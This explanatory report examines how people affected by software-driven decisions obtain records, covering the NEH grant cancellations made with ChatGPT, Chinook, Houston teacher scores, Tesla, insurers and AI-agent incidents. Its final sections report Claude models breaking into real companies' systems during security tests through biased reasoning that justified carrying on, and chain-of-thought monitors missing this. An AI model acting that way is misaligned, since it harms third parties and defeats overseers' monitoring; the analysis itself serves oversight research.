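A court can order a public body to hand over files that the people affected would not otherwise see. The plaintiffs in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* learned from such files that officials had used ChatGPT to choose which research grants to cancel. Visa applicants in Canada and teachers in Texas also challenged decisions made with software, but could not obtain the working notes or calculations behind those decisions.

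None of these cases involved an AI agent. In the grants case, ChatGPT only classified short texts, returning "yes" or "no" with a one-line explanation for each. People wrote the question, copied the answers into lists and sent the letters.

### How officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for work such as history books, archives and museum programmes. Its chair normally decides on grants after experts and an advisory council review the applications. In January 2025, presidential orders required agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff then rated every grant made since January 2021 by its connection to DEI, as low, medium, high or not applicable.

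McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 143-page ruling of 7 May 2026 by a federal trial judge in New York, describes how two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders in March 2025. Neither had worked in grant-making. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

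Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin each answer with yes or no and explain it in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

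ChatGPT's answer was yes for a project to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, with the explanation that the project shared "valuable cultural heritage". The answer was also yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of the laws of ancient Rome. Fox pasted the explanations word for word into a "DEI Rationale" column in the lists of grants to cancel.

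Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received these lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Between 1 and 3 April, more than 1,400 grantees lost awards worth over 100 million dollars in total, while about 40 grants from the Biden years remained in place.

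The notices gave other reasons. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's needs, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting money to the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or DOGE. DOGE staff had drafted the notices and sent them under McDonald's name. Nobody had checked whether individual grantees had broken their terms, so a grantee who proved compliance would have been disputing a reason that had played no part in the decision.

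### From 27 documents to 3,700

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued in May 2025. The government first filed 27 documents as its record of the decision. All of them came from the NEH, and none explained who had selected the grants or how.

In December 2025 the court ruled that this was not the whole record. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reports that sworn statements by the acting chair had already revealed DOGE's part in the process. The court could also name specific missing items, including a shared spreadsheet edited by several agencies and the attachments to important emails. These plaintiffs could therefore point to the gaps, which most challengers cannot do.

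DOGE employees' files belong in the record under the ordinary record rule if those employees helped to make the decision, even though they worked for a different body. McMahon also relied on the census case, where the first record had been incomplete too.

The government still objected that the plaintiffs had not justified looking outside its record. McMahon's *Order* (2025) overruled the objection because the plaintiffs had shown that the record was "far from complete" and that the government had not searched in good faith. It required searches of the files of every agency and person that had contributed to the decision, including texts sent through any messaging app. It also required Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Adam Wolfson, another NEH leader, to answer questions under oath, which courts rarely order.

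The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. It withheld 96 others as privileged, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court ordered it to hand those over.

| Record | How the plaintiffs could get it | What it helped to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Termination notices | Grantees received them | The government treated different projects alike, without individual findings |
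| "Biden Grants" list | Agency's record | Officials targeted grants for their link to the previous administration |
| Keyword list | Court-ordered production | Officials selected grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits |
| Prompt and ChatGPT's answers | Court-ordered production | Officials selected grants by viewpoint and by protected traits |
| Lists "to cancel" and "to keep" | Court-ordered production | DOGE controlled the selection |
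| McDonald's email of 1 April | Agency's record | DOGE, not the chair, made the decision |
| NEH staff's emails to grantees | The recipients had them, and the government produced copies | DOGE made the decision |
| Testimony of four officials | Court order | Nobody at DOGE read the applications, and Fox agreed with ChatGPT's rationales |

The two entries marked "agency's record" are based on the exhibit numbers in the opinion, which do not show whether those documents were among the first 27.

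These records supported three findings. The mass cancellation violated freedom of speech, because officials had targeted grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. It violated equal protection, because officials had used traits such as race and religion to select grants. Finally, DOGE had no legal power to end the grants.

The free-speech finding depended less on the ChatGPT spreadsheet than the spreadsheet's prominence in the case suggests. The government conceded that it had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI, and DOGE had said so on social media. But the government denied that it had classified grants by protected traits and maintained that McDonald had made the decision. The plaintiffs needed the internal records most on these two points.

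### What the one-line rationales could prove

McMahon treated ChatGPT's rationales mainly as evidence of why officials had acted. The free-speech claim did not depend on whether a label was correct. Once a grant had the label, officials marked it for cancellation, so even an absurd rationale documented why a grantee lost the money.

On equal protection, she also found that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had classified a grant as DEI solely because it involved a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, ChatGPT had labelled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

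A one-line explanation from ChatGPT is weak evidence of what determined its answer. The prompt required the answer first and the explanation second, so the explanation may simply justify an answer the model had already given. The opinion itself suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied rationales simply to satisfy Fox.

The opinion's comparison of two projects is more persuasive. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read about war. This resembles a replay with one fact changed, although the projects differed in other ways. Because the prompt and the descriptions survive, someone with access to the same version of the model could run a cleaner test by removing "Chinese American" from the first description and repeating the prompt many times.

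The equal protection finding does not depend on such a test, because Fox's testimony showed that he had adopted the racial ground himself, whatever caused ChatGPT's answer. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked why the Colfax film counted as DEI, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

### The defence that ChatGPT did it

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers to cancel grants. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes.

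Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify a single grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. If he had checked each answer and noted where he disagreed, the government could have shown that a person had exercised judgement. The absence of such notes supported the plaintiffs' account that this review never took place.

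The same reasoning should apply to an agency that lets an AI agent cancel grants with no person involved. The agency would still have selected the model and written its instructions. But the challengers would have no testimony like Fox's.

The ruling leaves open how much an agency must explain about a model's output. The Authors Guild plaintiffs also claimed the cancellations were arbitrary under the APA, but McMahon did not decide that claim because recent Supreme Court orders cast doubt on whether her court could hear it in a dispute about grant money. A future challenger can cite her ruling to argue that an agency is responsible for the classifications it adopts, but not as precedent that asking ChatGPT a vague question is arbitrary in itself.

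### Messages that no longer existed

McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had also used the messaging app Signal, and some of their messages had been set to disappear. The scholarly associations asked for sanctions. McMahon criticised the officials' record-keeping but refused the request. The associations had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed their case. They also had not proved that anyone deleted the messages to keep them out of the lawsuit.

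Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a court may presume that the missing material was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive its opponent of it. Gross negligence is not enough. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order milder measures, but none stronger than needed to repair the harm. An agency that let a routine setting delete an agent's log would therefore probably escape the presumption, even if the person challenging its decision had no other evidence of what the agent did.

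The court ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not order it to pay the grants. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the case was still open in late August.

### Canada's Chinook tool

Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook in 2018 to speed up decisions on visitor visas, study permits and work permits. The tool, built on Microsoft Excel, displays information from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet, so an officer can see many applicants on one screen without opening each file. It can flag keywords and risk indicators, and it offers standard wording for refusals. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and that officers make every decision.

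An officer could write working notes in the spreadsheet while reviewing applications. The department kept the final decision and the reasons that the officer transferred to the main case system, but not the spreadsheets or the notes in them. A lawyer who obtained the official file could therefore see the finished reasons, but not how the applicant's row had looked, which flags had appeared in it or what the officer had first written.

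The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian citizen who wanted to start a business in Canada. The applicant argued that using Chinook made the decision unfair and that nobody had explained how reliable the software was. The court found that an officer had made the decision. It accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, despite the department's position that Chinook contains no AI, but considered this irrelevant. The court assessed whether the decision was reasonable in light of the reasons and the record, and found that it was.

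This approach protects applicants from badly reasoned refusals, whatever software the officer used. The Federal Court regularly sets aside visa refusals when the officer's notes do not connect the conclusion to the evidence. But the approach gives applicants little protection from influences that the final reasons omit. Suppose a risk flag led an officer to distrust an applicant, and the officer then chose a standard sentence about weak family ties. If the file contained some support for that sentence, the court could uphold the refusal, and the record that might have shown the flag's influence would be gone.

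The New York plaintiffs had an advantage because the missing spreadsheets still existed and other documents referred to them. A Canadian applicant may suspect that the deleted notes mattered but has no comparable way to show what they said.

### Houston's teacher scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the claim that survived was based on the lack of information. The school district rated teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much each had improved their pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method as a trade secret.

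Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur. It had also told teachers that it could not simply correct one person's score, because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

A federal court rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial. Public employees who have a protected interest in their jobs must get a meaningful chance to contest the grounds for dismissal. The court reasoned that teachers who could not check whether their scores were right did not have this chance. They did not have to prove that any particular score was wrong, which they could not have done without the missing information.

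The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It reasoned that the company could keep the method secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

This argument could apply to a public body whose agent runs on a model with encrypted reasoning. The body could not excuse itself by saying that its supplier withholds the reasoning. It would have a better answer than Houston had if it kept the full inputs and could replay the decision, because the person affected could then test the result without seeing the supplier's secrets.

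In 2017 the highest Dutch administrative court ruled on the use of AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature sites. It held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and on their own initiative, because otherwise the people affected would face a black box they could not effectively challenge. Under this approach, people can contest a result without first having to win a dispute about disclosure.

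### Starting from the notice alone

The grants case comes close to a test of what challengers can prove without internal records. In July 2025, before the government had disclosed the use of ChatGPT or the details of DOGE's role, McMahon found in a preliminary ruling that the plaintiffs would probably win on freedom of speech but had not shown that they would probably win on DOGE's lack of authority. They added the equal protection claims only after they had obtained the internal records. The early evidence, which already included more than the notices, therefore supported one of the three grounds on which they eventually won.

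| | What the person received | What it could prove alone | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | A near-identical letter with general grounds | The agency gave no reason specific to the project | Spreadsheets, emails and testimony |
| Chinook | A refusal letter, typically with standard grounds | The stated grounds were brief or formulaic | The officer's final reasons and the application file |
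| Houston | A score | The district had rated the teacher poorly | Evidence that nobody outside SAS could verify the score |

Even the Houston teachers could not tell from the notice whether anyone could check their scores. They learned from the district's own answers and documents that the district could not verify the calculations either.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when records do not show what happened, and these courts placed it on different parties. In New York, the government had to search again until it produced the material. In Houston, the district risked having to stop using a score it could not explain. In the Canadian case, the applicant bore the uncertainty, because the court judged the refusal on the reasons the department had chosen to keep.

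## Disputes and incidents at private companies

The record rule binds public agencies, but a private company mostly decides what records to keep and who can see them. Outsiders tend to ask to see them only after something has gone wrong. Tesla and two American health insurers faced lawsuits over software whose records they held themselves. Only Anthropic's records concern AI agents. The company held the transcripts of security tests in which its models broke into real companies' systems, and it separately let an outside evaluator read a confidential report on its models' risks.

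### The crash file Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle. The driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that relies on the driver to watch the road, and was reaching for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, her family and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective.

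The best record of the car's last seconds was a file Tesla calls a collision snapshot. The news site Electrek (2025) compiled a chronology from the trial transcript, though its account is very hostile to Tesla. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its sensor video and other data into one file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. This left Tesla with the only copy anyone could easily open, though deleting a file after upload may be an ordinary way to save space. Electrek reports that the police tried repeatedly to get the data from Tesla.

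The plaintiffs obtained the snapshot from the wreck after hiring Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the Autopilot computer. According to The Spokesman-Review, a hacker who had spent years taking such computers apart was also confident he could find the snapshot. Their work showed that Tesla had received the file, despite its repeated denials. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing the evidence, while Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. The recovered file proves that the denials were wrong but cannot show which explanation is true.

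The Spokesman-Review describes the snapshot as showing what the cameras detected before the crash, including the young woman. But Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs mainly challenged Autopilot's design, arguing that Tesla had not restricted it to the roads it was built for and did not adequately check whether drivers were paying attention. They could have made the argument about roads without the snapshot.

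In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, held Tesla responsible for a third of that, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much of the $200 million, if any, reflects the missing data. Tesla called the verdict wrong, but the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026.

Later claimants also learned from the case what to ask for. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman, who had no direct knowledge of this case, explains that a crashed Tesla normally sends the company operating data, such as whether Autopilot was on. A claimant who knows this can request that upload specifically, which makes it harder for the company to deny that it exists.

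The storm agent ran on servers that belong to the insurer and its suppliers. If the insurer deleted the event log, an expert working for the homeowner with the damaged roof would have no device from which to recover it.

### Health insurers and the doctors who sign

UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict in managing care after hospital stays, such as nursing home care. The patients were covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of American public health insurance for older people. Cigna used software called PxDx, which compares a procedure with the diagnoses the insurer accepts for it and flags mismatches for refusal. Patients in both disputes say that, in practice, software made decisions a doctor was supposed to make.

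| | UnitedHealth, nH Predict | Cigna, PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | The tool overrode doctors, and staff who departed from its predictions risked discipline | Doctors signed refusals in bulk without opening patients' files |
| Insurer's reply | The tool is a guide and does not decide coverage | PxDx is simple sorting that speeds up payment, and is not AI |
| What the courts have ruled | Contract claims can proceed, and UnitedHealth must hand over documents | Some claims can proceed |
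| Finding that software replaced doctors | None | None |

The suit against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth's own coverage terms stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, so that the first phase would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians for the named plaintiffs. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court refused in September 2025, partly because two phases would cause delay and duplication.

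Although the court did not need to say so, that ruling mattered because only UnitedHealth has the data to check how often payment stopped on the day the tool had predicted. The suit has eight named plaintiffs. Even if UnitedHealth stopped paying for all eight on the predicted day, the doctors might have agreed with the tool each time. But if that happened to 95% of 50,000 patients, whatever their doctors had written, it would be very hard to believe it was a coincidence. No single patient's file would show that pattern.

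The plaintiffs asked for seven categories of material. UnitedHealth opposed the request in a 50-page brief, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on 9 March 2026 in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the judge granted six of the seven at least in part. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, say the court allowed questions about the tool because the dispute was over whether the insurer had kept the contractual promises in its coverage terms. An insurer that had promised only "a decision" might have had to disclose much less.

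The plaintiffs took 28 months to get this order, and the documents go to their lawyers, not to other patients. In May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for discovery and class certification, and the case was still far from trial that summer. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August by the Estate of Gene B. Lokken, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence more than a year after the deadline.

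#### What 1.2 seconds can prove

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Patients sued in California a few months later, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Such a ruling means that the allegations would be enough to win if the patients proved them, but it does not establish that they are true.

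An average can mislead, because a doctor who studied a list of 50 claims for a minute and then approved them all would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. But doctors could not read 300,000 medical files in 100 hours, however they divided the time. A very short review time can rule out that someone read a file, but a long one can't show that they did. The doctor may have been on the phone, and a log of the click would not record that. An insurer worried about its review times could disable the button for 30 seconds, which would raise the average without making anyone read.

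In its reply, Cigna shifts the argument from review times to what PxDx does. If the software only matches codes against an agreed list, a doctor who reads the file might add nothing, and by Brandes's test there would be no decision to record. This is a fair defence of the software, but it does not help Cigna if the plan or the law promised patients a doctor's judgement, which is the issue in the lawsuit.

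For a storm claim above 5,000 euros, it would help to record when the handler opened each document, as well as when the claim was approved. If the handler never opened the weather replies, a reviewer could then tell, without relying on the handler's memory, that nobody had considered the distance to the station.

### What the models believed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. Each model was given a fictional target and told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The transcripts contain each run's chain of thought, tool calls and results. Anthropic concluded from them that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to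 misbehaviour.

In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written about its beliefs. The new assessment finds "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The most serious case was a run of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic examined in several ways, each depending on a different assumption.

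| Method | Result for Claude Mythos 5 | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | It clearly called evidence a sign of the real internet in three cases, about 1% | The text reflects what drove the actions |
| Showing each tool result alone to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably from real systems | Nothing earlier in the run was a good reason to judge differently |
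| Stopping the run and asking | It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when told the answer was private | The question does not create the answer |
| Editing the evidence and rerunning | Signs of a real system changed what it wrote but not what it did | The edited run behaves like the original |
| Translating the model's internal activity into words | Weak signs that the text was sometimes more confident than the internal state | The translation is accurate |

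The comparison between 1% and 79% is uneven because the fresh copies answered a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task and mentioned the issue only when it came up. In 27% of cases, the original model's text did not address the question. It had also read in its prompt that there was no internet, which is some reason to treat a convincing website as part of the exercise. The comparison does establish that the model could recognise the evidence when someone presented it.

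The edited reruns are a form of replay and give better evidence. When the model was about to commit to its harmful plan, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. So the action probably did not depend on the sentence "this is a simulation".

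When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never used its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's belief about the host may have affected what it did, but only once it was nearly certain. It may instead have taken the line as an instruction. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, hints that would have made a careful person check did not slow the model down.

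The method also produced a different result for a different model, which is a reason to trust it. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the assumption did influence its actions. A third model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it carried on, so its good behaviour in the original transcript was partly luck.

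Anthropic acknowledges three weaknesses in these experiments. A Claude model invented the replies from the outside world in the longer reruns, some misconduct in the reruns may have come from the model continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the results. It therefore places most trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions, because researchers know those methods best. That ranking is hard to accept after July, because Anthropic reached the conclusion it had to withdraw by reading the chain of thought, and the model's answers changed with the wording of the question. A sceptical reviewer would give more weight to the differences between edited runs, where a grader's errors largely cancel out.

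Software that reads transcripts can make the same mistake as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that search chains of thought for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 run because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that read only the tool calls and results would not be misled by the reasoning, but they would also miss anything it reveals.

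Even a company searching its own files can miss relevant records. The search behind Anthropic's July disclosure covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those runs in August, only while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

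Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its reading of that run line by line. They have no similar way to challenge the claim that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.

### What a redaction can hide

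METR had already reviewed another Anthropic document. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, leaves out some material. One of its main claims is that if a model acted against the company's interests, other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. That claim depends a good deal on how well the company monitors its models' work, and an appendix describes how it does this.

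Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

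This does not show that Anthropic withheld the examples for that reason. An honest company might also remove them, because details of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. Whatever the motive, readers cannot examine the examples.

According to a statement in the review, Anthropic made no redactions to it, but that statement does not cover the risk report. A company can redact both its own report and the reviewer's account of it, so a reader has to ask about both. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review but did not use it, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. A veto is still a problem for anyone who reads several such reviews, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared.

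The October reviewers also had limited access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which gave them more of the company's account than the public saw, but they had no logs to compare it with. METR's next assessment went much further. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

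METR had better access, but outsiders are less able to check the resulting report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers who doubt the estimate have little besides METR's reputation to judge it by.

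METR has improved the terms on which it accepts redactions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

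Reviewers who say they relied on withheld examples should also say whether those examples made them more or less confident. A statement such as "the withheld examples made us less confident in the monitoring" lets readers adjust their own confidence without revealing anything an attacker could use. The October finding included this information, and it is the most useful part of the review for someone who will never see the examples.

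### Who chooses what outsiders see

| | Court order | Company's own publication | Reviewer the company has agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the material | A judge, from what the other side asks for | The company | The company and the reviewer, by contract |
| Who can read it | The parties' lawyers, and the public if it comes up at trial | Anyone | The reviewer, while others read the conclusions |
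| Speed in these cases | 28 months from the UnitedHealth complaint to the main order | Under two months from Anthropic's first account to its correction | Eleven weeks of work at Anthropic |
| If the company holds something back | The judge can penalise it, if someone notices | Usually nothing happens | The reviewer can say so, if the contract allows |

Of these ways of getting records, only a court order is one that a company cannot decline and lets the injured person's side choose the questions. A court ordered UnitedHealth to produce seven categories of documents about nH Predict, which the company would be unlikely to have volunteered. But a judge can only order a company to produce a file that somebody knows or suspects to exist. Tesla's denials were disproved only after years, because a second copy of the evidence had survived in the car.

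Publication is faster and reaches the public. It is most convincing when it includes the raw record and when it goes against the company's interest, as when Anthropic replaced a flattering explanation with a less flattering one. Its weakness is that the company chooses which incidents to publish. Cigna, for example, did not publish its doctors' review times, and it is hard to imagine an insurer that would.

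A reviewer chosen by the company can read material that no company would publish, and can start before anyone has been hurt. Preparing for the review may also help, since Anthropic found its missing transcripts while getting them ready for METR. But the reviewer depends on the company for the next invitation, has no authority over the people affected, and cannot act on their behalf. METR can report that monitoring is weak but cannot order Anthropic to fix it, and a court could not treat METR's opinion as a finding.

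The homeowner needs a cheaper option than any of these for a refused claim of 4,200 euros. German civil courts have no equivalent of American discovery. A judge can order the insurer to produce a document, but someone has to identify it first, and the homeowner has never heard of an event log. The insurer could fix this by adding a sentence to the refusal letter saying that it holds a log of how its software decided the claim and will keep it until a stated date.
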